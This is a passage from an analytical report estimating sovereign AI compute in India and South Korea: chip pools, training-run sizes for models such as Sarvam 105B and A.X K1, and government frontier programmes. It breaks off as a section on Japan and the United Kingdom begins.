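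The government has also changed the terms for its next 10,000 chips. It will buy five years of time on them in advance to guarantee their owners an income. At ₹115–140 per chip per hour, that would cost ₹50–60 billion, about half the mission's original budget, before users paid any of it back.

### What 38,000 chips amount to

The IndiaAI Mission had 38,231 chips in March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). This count has tended to exceed the number of chips installed. In mid-2025, the government had approved 34,333 chips, but companies had installed only about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

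The stock is a mixture of chips with different speeds. The first round of bidding brought in 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, which have the same peak speed. The third round added 1,300 H100s, 800 H200s and 1,050 of Google's Trillium chips, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. The rest include AMD's MI300X, which is about 1.3 times as fast as an H100, Intel's Gaudi 2, which is less than half as fast, and some much slower Amazon chips.

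| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100s and H200s from the first and third rounds | 16,476 | 16,500 |
| Google Trillium | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| All others, at 0.4 to 1.1 each | 20,705 | 8,000–23,000 |
| Total | 38,231 | 26,000–40,000 |

Prices help narrow this down. A Gaudi 2 costs ₹57 an hour, an H100 about ₹140 and an MI300X ₹168, so price follows speed fairly closely. The average price of ₹115 is 82% of the H100's, which suggests a total of about 31,000 H100 equivalents, and 30,000 seems a fair round estimate.

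India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in February 2026 that 20,000 more chips would arrive within weeks, according to NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000*. TelecomLive's *India to more than double its GPU capacity in six months* reported a larger promise of over 50,000 by the summer. In October the government's Digital India site still listed the total as "more than 38 thousand".

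If 30,000 H100-equivalents worked as one machine, they could perform about 1e26 FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic, a fifth of the smallest benchmark, but India's chips can't be combined this way. They are in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*, and more than a dozen companies run them. Training needs much faster links between chips than those between ordinary commercial data centres. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon chips also need different software, and the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones at each training step.

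Individual blocks within the pool can serve as training clusters. Gnani.ai's hours equal about 1,500 chips running for 360 days, all on one fast network. The mission's largest known allocation for a single user is the 4,096 H100s that Yotta received for the startup Sarvam AI in May 2025, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. A 5e26 FLOP training run would take almost ten years on that block.

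### Sarvam and Param2

The mission has chosen to support 20 proposals for foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. The best-known resulting models are Sarvam 30B, Sarvam 105B and Param2, all shown at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Param2 comes from BharatGen, a publicly funded group of universities.

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes both models as trained from scratch, entirely in India, on the mission's chips. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, also lists both as trained from scratch, along with the company's much smaller Sarvam-1. Sarvam M, the company's model just before the 30B and 105B, was adapted from Mistral Small. Open Source For You's *Sovereign 17B AI Chipset Debuts* reports that BharatGen built Param2 from scratch on government-backed machines.

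All three are mixture-of-experts models, so only the active parameters count towards training compute. The table uses the usual rule of thumb with the developers' token counts. Active parameter counts for the Sarvam models come from Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). The BharatGen figures come from its *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026) and the page for its earlier *Param-1-Instruct*.

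| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | A 5e26 run is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Param-1 | 2.9 billion (all) | 7.5 trillion | 1.3e23 FLOP | 3,800 times |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion (2.4 billion) | 16 trillion | 2.3e23 FLOP | 2,200 times |
| Param2 | 17 billion (2.4 billion) | 22 trillion | 3.2e23 FLOP | 1,600 times |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion (10 billion) | 12 trillion | 7.2e23 FLOP | 700 times |

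Sarvam 105B used about three times as much training compute as the model that the Saudi data authority built from scratch, but only a seventh as much as the Emirati K2-V2.

A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain these sizes. At 40% of peak speed, Sarvam's 4,096 H100s could have pretrained both of its models in about a week. It probably took longer, because chips tend to run less efficiently on mixture-of-experts models and Sarvam also needed compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But in 100 days the same cluster could have done a 1.4e25 FLOP run, which is 20 times the compute used to pretrain Sarvam 105B. Staying well below that was probably sensible for a first large model.

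In April 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam 105B 18 points on its Intelligence Index, against 33 for OpenAI's similarly sized open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Sarvam 105B solved 1.5% of tasks on a hard test of working in a computer terminal, while Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air solved 20.5%. In Sarvam AI's own comparisons in Indian languages, judged by Google's Gemini 3, the model beat its rivals about 90% of the time. The company chose the test and the competitors, but a model built for 22 Indian languages could well be better at them than a larger general one.

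Sarvam is now training a model with over a trillion parameters, meant to compete in coding, cybersecurity and science. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar said in July 2026 that it should arrive within six months (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). If 3–9% of the parameters are active and Sarvam trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, the run will take between 4e24 and 1.6e25 FLOP. That would put Sarvam roughly level with Mistral in training compute, but still at least 30 times below the benchmark. The run would also give an Indian team the intermediate-scale experience it would need before trying anything larger.

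### Private and foreign data centres

Yotta is planning a much bigger cluster than anything in the mission's pool. It will have 20,736 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, according to NE Herald's *Yotta’s Mega AI Power Play*, equivalent to about 52,000 H100s. The chips will go into a 60-megawatt building in Greater Noida, near Delhi, and cost over $2 billion, IT Voice reports. Yotta also talks about having more than a million chips within three to five years, but has announced no funding on that scale.

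Nvidia, the cluster's supplier, has also agreed to rent part of it for its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, for more than $1 billion over four years. At $2–4 per chip-hour, that would pay for 7,000 to 14,000 chips, or between a third and two thirds of the cluster.

Three larger projects would raise the national total. Google plans a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam on the east coast, with the Indian companies Adani and Airtel as partners. OpenAI has agreed to take space in data centres that Tata Consultancy Services is developing. Reliance plans a gigawatt-scale campus at Jamnagar in Gujarat.

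| Site | Owner | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta, Greater Noida | Yotta | Nvidia for part, other cloud customers for the rest |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | Google, with partners for power, buildings and cables | Google and its cloud customers |
| Tata Consultancy Services | Tata for the buildings, chips unclear | OpenAI first |
| Jamnagar | Reliance | Reliance's own services and outside customers |
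| Emirati-financed supercomputer | G42 | Indian researchers and companies |

These three plans mainly specify power and money, neither of which determines the number of chips. A gigawatt of IT power at the efficiency of Meta's Hyperion would support 2.25 million H100-equivalents and cost about $38 billion. A reasonable estimate for the three together is about one gigawatt by 2030, since each would have to break ground on most of its capacity by 2027.

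### The Emirati-financed supercomputer

In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 agreed to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with Abu Dhabi's AI university and the American chip company Cerebras. The Indian and Emirati governments formalised the deal in May. An exaflop is 1e18 operations per second, so the machine would be as fast as 4,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 8,000 if it refers to 16-bit. At 40% of its quoted speed, it could perform about 3e25 FLOP in 100 days, nearly 40 times the compute used to train Sarvam 105B.

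Joshi sees the deal as a model of "managed interdependence", in which India gets a machine on its own soil under its own rules. The rules require data to stay in India and place the system under the country's governance framework, so they give India a say over the machine's data and use, but they don't give it the administrator accounts. Joshi also notes reports that G42 is setting up a network of sites that it "builds, owns, and operates" for governments, with India as its first customer.

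The machine is currently foreign compute hosted in India, though it serves Indian users. If G42 withdrew its staff, Indian engineers would find it harder to run than Nvidia servers, because Cerebras makes wafer-sized processors with their own software, and few people outside the company know them well. A dispute with Abu Dhabi or Washington could also stop support. India could improve its position cheaply by asking for trained local operators and a right to take over the machine in an emergency.

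### Use first, or train first

Many Indians in the industry think the country shouldn't try to train leading models at all. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, has long argued that India should leave that expensive work to others and concentrate on putting AI to use for its 1.4 billion people. Sahdev criticises the mission's budget on related grounds. He argues that compute gets cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, and that chips are close to scrap within eight years or so. Good data in India's many languages, he says, keeps its value, and nobody else will collect it.

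The low demand for the mission's chips supports this. So does the price of catching up, since one benchmark-sized cluster costs $2.5 billion, more than twice the mission's entire budget. But Sahdev's point about falling prices holds only for a fixed level of capability. The compute used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, much faster than its price falls, so a country that waits for cheaper chips will only be able to afford models that are behind the frontier.

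The usual argument for training models domestically is that a country that only uses AI depends on whoever supplies it. Joshi argues that states can't fully protect sensitive data or capture AI's economic value if foreign companies own and run the technology. The American order that cut off Anthropic's models for nineteen days in June 2026 showed that access can be withdrawn. CNAS now counts 11 sovereign AI projects in India, more than in any other country. It finds that more governments are training models from scratch because they fear being cut off.

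That fear is a better argument for domestic inference than for frontier training. The mission's known H100s and H200s could already run at least 250 copies of the open-weight Kimi K3. Sarvam has launched a service that runs leading models on Indian servers, and its co-founder Vivek Raghavan talks of "token sovereignty", meaning that India should meet more of its AI demand domestically. Running models domestically would protect India from a sudden interruption, but not from the leading developers ceasing to release open weights. To prepare for that, India needs people who know how to train large models, and Sarvam's and BharatGen's moderate-sized training runs are a fairly cheap way to build that expertise.

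### What the state could command

| Test | The mission's pool | Yotta's new cluster | Emirati supercomputer | Google and OpenAI sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Mostly private Indian companies | Yotta | G42 | Google; unclear for OpenAI |
| Operation | Mostly Indian staff | Yotta's staff | Probably G42 and Cerebras | Google; probably OpenAI or its cloud supplier |
| Reservation | Indian users, with spare time for sale worldwide | Nvidia for a large part | Indian users | Foreign companies |
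| Permission | Installed chips should keep running | The same, but a tenant is also the supplier | Washington can give orders to Cerebras | Washington can give orders to the operators |
| Endurance | Long enough for one run with good spares | Long enough for one run with good spares | Poor without foreign engineers | Poor without foreign engineers |

The pool does well on most of these tests. The main exceptions are the Google and Amazon chips, which those companies usually rent out through their own clouds, so the Indian bidder may only be reselling access to them. The five-year purchases will strengthen the government's claim to the next 10,000 chips.

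The state directly owns very little computing capacity. It has ordered a 1.1-exaflop AI system, which would equal 560 to 1,100 H100s, for a government data centre in Delhi. The National Supercomputing Mission's 40 machines have a combined capacity of 68 petaflops, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). About a thousand H100s could match that at the 64-bit precision normal in scientific work.

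India still needs American consent to import new chips. The United States has treated India as a trusted destination for sensitive exports since 2018, but the Biden administration's short-lived chip rule would have capped its imports. To develop an alternative, India's cabinet approved ₹1.275 trillion for semiconductors in July 2026, about twelve times the AI mission's budget, according to *India's Rs 1.27 Lakh Crore Semicon 2.0 Plan for Chip Design* (2026). The projects already under way mostly package chips or make older types. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* reports a plan for an Indian AI chip, but a foreign factory would almost certainly have to make it. Assembling servers locally is more useful in the short run. The Indian company Netweb has a ₹17 billion order to build Nvidia B200 servers for the mission, according to Entrepreneur India's *Netweb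 Technologies Secures INR 1,734 Cr Order to Strengthen AI infrastructure*, so it should have engineers who can repair them.

By 2030 the Indian government could have a claim on about 110,000 H100-equivalents: 30,000 in today's pool, 25,000 from the next 10,000 chips if they are Blackwells, 52,000 at Yotta and about a thousand in Delhi. The total would be lower if Yotta supplied the mission's next round from the same cluster.

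| Chips | H100-equivalents | 100-day run, 16-bit | 100-day run, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's block in the pool | 4,100 | 1.4e25 FLOP | 2.8e25 FLOP |
| Yotta's new cluster | 52,000 | 1.8e26 FLOP | 3.6e26 FLOP |
| All under national command | 110,000 | 3.8e26 FLOP | 7.6e26 FLOP |
| All expected on Indian soil, with 1 gigawatt at the three large projects | 2.4 million | 8e27 FLOP | 1.7e28 FLOP |

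The third row adds up chips that no network connects. Yotta's cluster is the realistic choice for a national run. Using all of it, an Indian team could complete 5e26 FLOP in about four and a half months with 8-bit arithmetic, or nine months with 16-bit. To free the whole cluster, the government would have to displace Nvidia, which it would need for the next generation of chips. Without Nvidia's share, the remaining 16,000 to 34,000 H100-equivalents might not be enough even in the best case, which requires 27,000. India could not complete a run of 3e28 FLOP unless it took over most of the foreign companies' sites.

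Jamnagar could change this more than anything the mission is likely to buy. If Reliance filled 100 megawatts there with its own chips, the same capacity that Humain and DataVolt are building at Oxagon, the chips could finish a 5e26 FLOP training run in a little over two months. An Indian company would own and operate them, all on one site. But the chips and their building would cost nearly $4 billion, and Reliance would want paying customers, who may well be American.

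## South Korea

South Korea's AI plans center on Korean ownership. In 2025 the government and four of the country's largest companies agreed to install more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, but the companies want most of theirs for work on cars, semiconductors and factories. Several Korean teams have trained large models from scratch, though the best-documented one used less than half as much compute as the Emirati model K2-V2.

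### Who gets the 260,000 chips

The table shows the division that NVIDIA (2025) announced that October, with each Blackwell chip counted as 2.5 H100s.

| Buyer | Chips | Main purpose | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 50,000 | Cloud computing for researchers, startups and model developers | 125,000 |
| Samsung Electronics | 50,000 | Designing and making semiconductors | 125,000 |
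| SK Group | 50,000 | Semiconductor research and an industrial cloud | Up to 125,000 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Self-driving cars and factories | 125,000 |
| Naver Cloud | 60,000 | Business services and industrial AI | 30,000–150,000 |
| Total | 260,000 | | About 530,000–650,000 |

Naver's range is wide because its order includes an unstated number of RTX PRO 6000s, which are better suited to simulation and small models. Each does about half as much arithmetic as an H100 and lacks the fast direct links of Nvidia's training chips. SK also plans to use some RTX PRO 6000s.

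Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in November 2026 that the government had secured the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s, a common Blackwell type, and expected the rest of the 50,000 by early 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*). About 10,000 were already in use (CNA, 2026, *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies*). "Secured" may include chips still on order. Early 2027 looks too soon for all 50,000, because 15,000 of them are meant for a national centre that won't reach full capacity until 2028.

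Bae's count leaves out the 210,000 chips promised to companies, which look less certain. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and Elon Musk, whose companies are large customers, wrote that many of Huang's supply deals had rested on a handshake. Nvidia reconfirmed the Korean plan the next day. The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026) gives the total as "up to" 260,000, where Nvidia had first announced "over" 260,000. Musk was not writing specifically about South Korea, and Nvidia has a strong incentive to sell the chips. But if the pledge isn't backed by a contract, the buyers could also order fewer. Naver's order is probably the safest of the four, since Nvidia has just paid 1.34 trillion won (about $1 billion) for 4.13% of Naver as part of a joint data-centre business.

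If all these chips were used to train one model for 100 days, they could perform about 2e27 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, four times as much as the largest run of 2025. To pool them, the government would have to persuade or order five sets of owners to stop their own work, then connect their sites with very fast links. As in the Emirates, cable capacity matters more than distance. For a model with 500 billion parameters, about the size of the largest Korean ones, exchanging corrections between two sites over 140,000 training steps would take more than four months at 100 gigabits per second, but only a day or two at 10 terabits per second. The run would probably have to exclude the RTX chips.

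### The state's clusters and the Haenam centre

The government's first purchase was about 13,000 chips for 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion), which three Korean cloud companies run, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). The companies keep some of the chips for their own use.

| Operator | Chips | For government use | Largest government cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
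| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200s | 6,120 | 4,080 |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200s | 2,296 | Not stated |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200s | 2,040 | 2,040 |

The government's share is about 23,000 H100-equivalents. NHN's largest cluster has 10,000 of them and would need almost four years to complete a 5e26 FLOP run with 16-bit arithmetic, or two with 8-bit. The government has therefore bought a good national research service, but no single cluster large enough for a team to attempt a run of that size.

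The National AI Computing Center will probably be bigger. Construction began on 3 August 2026 at Haenam, in the far south-west, where land and renewable power are easier to find than around Seoul. *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026) reports a budget of over 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) from 2026 to 2030, a confirmed power supply of 40 megawatts and a capacity of 15,000 advanced chips by 2028. Some users should get access in 2027 through an existing Samsung SDS data centre.

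Fifteen thousand B200s are equivalent to 37,500 H100s. At the efficiency of OpenAI's Abilene site, they would need about 31 megawatts, or 37 to 47 with cooling, which is consistent with the 40-megawatt figure. However, the operators have not committed to the B200. With chips as efficient as those planned for Meta's Hyperion, 40 megawatts could support 60,000 to 75,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 5e26 FLOP run in about 100 to 120 days with 8-bit arithmetic.

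KOACC, a joint venture of nine Korean members, will build and run the centre. Samsung SDS leads the venture, and the other members include Naver Cloud, Kakao, the telecoms company KT and the regional government.

Haenam's chips are for Korean companies and research institutes, but foreign companies have separate projects. Amazon and SK are developing a data centre of about 100 megawatts for Amazon's cloud at Ulsan, on the south-east coast. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to develop sites with SK in the south-west, the same region as Haenam, and with Samsung at Pohang. These projects would add foreign compute hosted in South Korea, even where a Korean company owns the building.

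### The national model contest

In June 2025 the government launched a contest to develop Korean foundation models that would reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The government lends the teams chips and eliminates the weakest after each round. The five initial teams were LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. The government eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026, and the startup Motif Technologies later took one of the vacant places.

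The second round, in August, eliminated Motif. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Experts awarded 35 and users 25, and the judges thought Motif's model less useful in practice. No more than five points separated the best and worst teams in any category, and a different team came top in each.

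This is a reasonable way to choose a supplier for ministries and factories, but an odd way to find the team most likely to reach the frontier. Motif had 768 B200s and fewer than 30 people, according to SemiAnalysis. In 100 days those chips could perform about 7e24 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, so training Motif 3 probably took less than a fiftieth of the compute of the largest 2025 run. Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to the published tests, but Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to the ministry's answers in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026).

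Even Motif 3 was well short of the 95% target, which would be a score of about 62 based on Claude Fable 5.2's 65 in November. SemiAnalysis put Upstage's model ten points below Motif's. These comparisons are rough because Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its tests.

Each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026, up from 768. The ministry values this at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months. With that many chips, a team would need 16 years to complete a 5e26 FLOP training run in 16-bit arithmetic, or eight years in 8-bit. Bae acknowledged in the summer that 735 B200s, roughly the earlier allocation, were too few to develop a world-class frontier model (Yun, 2026, *SKT's A.X K2 Outperforms Chinese Models in Math and Korean*).

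### A.X K1, from chips to FLOP

SK Telecom has published enough about its contest entries to check how well a Korean team uses its hardware. A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token. SK Telecom trained it from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2e24 FLOP

Grok 4 took about 250 times as much.

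The chip count gives a second estimate of training compute, 2.5e24 FLOP. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) describes a plan to use 1,024 H200s for 75 days at 3.84e14 FLOP per second each. In tests on the cluster, the first set-up ran at only a quarter of that speed. It spread each group of the model's experts over 32 chips, which had to exchange data constantly across a slow network. Engineers cut this to eight chips per group and rearranged the model's layers, which nearly tripled the speed. Eight-bit arithmetic and a further improvement raised it to 3e14 FLOP per second per chip. That was still below the plan, so after several days of training the company expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips.

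Pretraining took about 73 days. If SK Telecom used the smaller cluster for the first five days, the run took about 110,000 chip-days, and 2e24 FLOP implies an average of 2.1e14 FLOP per second per chip. This is 70% of the best speed in the tests, which is plausible for a run with interruptions and some training on long texts. The two methods therefore agree fairly well.

The average is also only about half the 4e14 FLOP per second assumed in the standard conversion from chips to training compute. SK Telecom's next model, A.X K2, appears to have trained at a similarly low rate. It has 688 billion parameters, again with 33 billion active, and the company trained it on 8.5 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). That took about 1.7e24 FLOP, slightly less than A.X K1. Yun reports that training used 512 B200s for about 70 days, which comes to 2.2e14 FLOP per second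 for each H100-equivalent.

In SK Telecom's tests with A.X K1, 8-bit arithmetic made training 11% faster, far short of doubling its speed. A better network and more practice should speed up training. Until then, a Korean team's first very large run would probably take at least twice as long as the standard estimates.

A.X K2 is nevertheless a much better model than its predecessor. In SK Telecom's own tests, it beat six American and Chinese open-weight models on three sets of difficult mathematics problems. It was weaker at web research, solving 9% of one set of tasks against 29% for Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The largest source of its English web text was a collection that Nvidia publishes, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K2*. A supplier can't easily take back data that a team has already downloaded, so this dependence matters much less than dependence on chips.

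It is less clear who controlled the chips. CNAS records that SK Telecom procured the H200s for A.X K1 without state help. But the technical report discusses managed clouds such as Amazon's when explaining the slow network, so the company may have rented some of the chips.

### The 2027 frontier programme

The government now doubts that a contest can produce a frontier model. Bae said in August that the evaluation system lagged behind global standards. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that by the end of September his ministry was reviewing whether to hold the last round. Officials say Anthropic's Claude Mythos changed their view of the competition in April 2026. The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, but it will focus on models for particular industries.

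A separate programme will aim for the frontier from March 2027. The science ministry announced a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for it, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the choice was between giving several competing companies more chips and pooling everything in one effort. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the contestants told the ministry that the frontier would require pooling. Ryu also admitted that the contest had left eliminated companies with a stigma.

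The state will invest the money as equity so that the public shares in any profits, and the companies must add private funds. They may form a special purpose company, a new firm that exists only for this project. The ministry plans to hold a tender after parliament passes the 2027 budget and could name a winner in February, according to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Companies outside the current contest can also apply (Jie, 2026, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*). That would let Motif and Naver compete again.

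Critics mostly object to running two programmes at once. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to continue the contest. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state its goal and deadline, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", and warns against paying twice for the same data. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports both views. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon wrote that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the contest began, and that the country lacked a strategy.

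Choi's objection seems the most serious. If the largest training runs keep growing at the rate they have since 2020, they will be 25 times bigger in two years. The ministry says it wants a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. That is a more modest goal than matching OpenAI or Anthropic, but the Chinese models will also improve. Lee Seong-yeob's point is weaker, since a factory may well prefer a small, cheap model that it can run on its own machines.

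### What 4.7 trillion won buys

The government expects to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion won on training data. A Rubin chip performs about nine times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but about four times as many 16-bit ones. The cluster would therefore equal about 88,000 H100s if the team can train in 8-bit, but about 40,000 if it has to train in 16-bit.

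| How the team trains | Time for a 5e26 FLOP run on 10,000 Rubin chips |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, at 40% of peak speed | Under 3 months |
| 8-bit, at the share of peak speed A.X K2 reached | 9 months |
| 16-bit, at 40% of peak speed | 12 months |

The programme could probably do a training run as large as the largest of 2025 on a single Korean cluster in 2028. No team in the contest has enough chips now to come close. But the run would leave little time on the cluster for experiments, which usually take several times as much compute as the final run. Some of these experiments could move to the state's other clusters.

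The budget looks generous at 390 million won, or about $290,000, per chip. The 2025 purchase cost about 52 million won per H100-equivalent, and the new one would cost 44 million, a small improvement for two years of progress in chips. At Epoch AI's prices, which include buildings and power equipment, the same 3.9 trillion won would pay for about 170,000 H100-equivalents. The ministry may be allowing for several years of electricity and staff, or expecting a chip shortage to keep prices high. If not, it could buy a much larger cluster with the same money.

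Private money could also enlarge the programme, which would have 20,000 chips if companies matched the state won for won and spent the money in the same way. The Public Growth Fund, which combines state and private money, plans to invest over 10 trillion won ($7.5 billion) in AI-related sectors in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). Some of that might go to the winner. Even so, the state's 4.7 trillion won is less than OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

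### Memory chips as leverage

Unlike the countries discussed so far, South Korea is home to the main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs. This memory consists of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes nearly all the rest. If Korean deliveries stopped, Nvidia would be unable to finish most of its new chips once its memory stocks ran out.

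Supplying memory chips gives South Korea more leverage than hosting a data centre would. A host can interfere only with the computers on its own soil, whereas a memory shortage would slow data-centre construction everywhere, above all in the United States. South Korea also wants little in return. If Washington withheld all 260,000 chips in the plan, it would risk that slowdown over the equivalent of about 3% of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

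South Korea would find it difficult to stop deliveries of memory chips. Memory is one of the country's most valuable exports, and Samsung and SK Hynix are private companies that would lose their best customers. Their factories use American machines and design software, so the United States could retaliate against the memory industry. South Korea also relies on about 28,500 American troops stationed there for protection against the North.

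South Korea was itself the target of export controls in 2019, when Japan restricted three materials that Korean chipmakers needed. The companies found other suppliers and began making more of the materials at home, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Micron and the US government would presumably respond to a Korean embargo in the same way, though new memory factories take years to build.

Memory is therefore most useful as a deterrent and in negotiations before a crisis. Threatening to withhold it would help much less once a training run had begun, because the installed chips already contain their memory. South Korea could ask for guaranteed deliveries, spare parts and the right to repair its own machines, while its companies negotiate supply contracts. Those companies are already close to Nvidia. The Business Times' *Nvidia clinches deals with South Korean giants include SK Group*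 (2026) reported that Nvidia made new agreements with SK Group and others during Huang's June 2026 visit.

### Korean AI chips

Korean startups also design AI processors. Rebellions is a partner in SK Telecom's contest team, and FuriosaAI works with Upstage. The government plans to test such chips at Haenam while continuing to buy Nvidia's.

South Korean AI chips are better substitutes for Nvidia's in inference than in training. FuriosaAI's main chip, RNGD, performs about a quarter as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Rebellions' newest design roughly matches the H100 on paper, and Samsung can make it in South Korea. Both companies designed their processors mainly to run finished models. A large training run would also require fast links between tens of thousands of chips, and software already proven over months of continuous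 use at that scale. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on Nvidia chips even though Rebellions was in its consortium.

Nvidia and the government plan to connect Korean chips to Nvidia's platform through NVLink, its fast link between processors. This could help the startups find customers, but it would make their products depend on Nvidia's technology as well.

South Korea has a better chance than most countries of eventually replacing Nvidia's chips with its own, because it can design processors, manufacture them and supply the memory, though Samsung's factories still need Dutch lithography machines and American tools. Before 2030, Korean chips could more realistically handle everyday inference for ministries and companies, which would free Nvidia chips for training.

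### What the state could command

| Test | State chips at cloud companies | Haenam | Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver | Amazon's site at Ulsan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government | A Korean public-private venture | Each company | Probably Amazon |
| Operation | Korean staff | Korean staff | Mostly Korean staff | Amazon |
| Reservation | Researchers, startups and contest teams | Korean companies and institutes | The owners' own products and factories | Amazon's customers |
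| Permission | Installed chips should keep running | Installed chips should keep running | Installed chips should keep running | Washington can give orders to Amazon |
| Endurance | Long enough for one run with good spares | Long enough for one run with good spares | Long enough for one run with good spares | Poor without Amazon's staff |

South Korea does well on these tests, particularly on operation. Several of its companies run large data centres, and many of its engineers know the hardware. The Biden administration's chip rule largely spared South Korea, like France and other close allies, so new American limits would probably reach it later than most countries.

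Reservation is the weak point. The state can redirect its own chips fairly easily, but a company that uses its cluster to design memory or test self-driving cars would resist losing it for months. South Korea's emergency laws for mobilising private resources were written for a war with the North. A dispute with Washington over chips might not qualify, so the government would probably need the companies' consent.

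By 2030 the state should have about 213,000 H100-equivalents, with 125,000 from its share of the Nvidia plan and 88,000 from the frontier programme. The total would be lower if the ministry counted the Rubin chips towards the original 50,000. The larger totals below assume that the companies buy training chips rather than RTX PRO 6000s, and that Amazon's site adds about 170,000 H100-equivalents. They exclude OpenAI's sites, and would count some chips twice if SK installed part of its own order at Ulsan.

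| Chips | H100-equivalents | 100-day run, 16-bit | 100-day run, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contest team's allocation | 2,500 | 9e24 FLOP | 1.7e25 FLOP |
| Frontier programme | 88,000 | 1.4e26 FLOP | 6e26 FLOP |
| All under national command | 213,000 | 6e26 FLOP | 1.5e27 FLOP |
| The same with the four companies' chips | 740,000 | 2.4e27 FLOP | 5e27 FLOP |
| All expected on Korean soil by 2030 | 900,000 | 3e27 FLOP | 6e27 FLOP |

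A national training run would realistically have to use the frontier cluster, because the state's other chips are spread across several operators. Those chips could still be used for experiments. A programme built around a 5e26 FLOP run would need 160,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents for a year, which the cluster and the other chips together could just about provide. The team would first have to learn to train at a much larger scale than it has so far.

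South Korea's present plans would not allow a 3e28 FLOP training run. Even in the best case, the run would take 1.6 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice the number expected in the country. A cluster of that size would cost about 36 trillion won, almost eight times the frontier programme's budget. Korean companies do make investments that large. Samsung plans to spend about 360 trillion won on a semiconductor complex at Yongin, near Seoul. But Samsung expects to sell the chips made there, and it would also need to expect revenue from a training cluster before paying for one.

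## Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan and Britain both have assets that the Gulf states can't quickly buy. Japanese companies supply materials and machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and one of the world's leading AI laboratories has its headquarters in London, although it belongs to Google. But both countries are short of training compute. Japan has a partly funded plan for a cluster that could match the compute used in the largest training run of 2025 in about a month, but it won't open until mid-2028. Britain's public machines are much smaller than that cluster.

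### Money for chip factories and money for training

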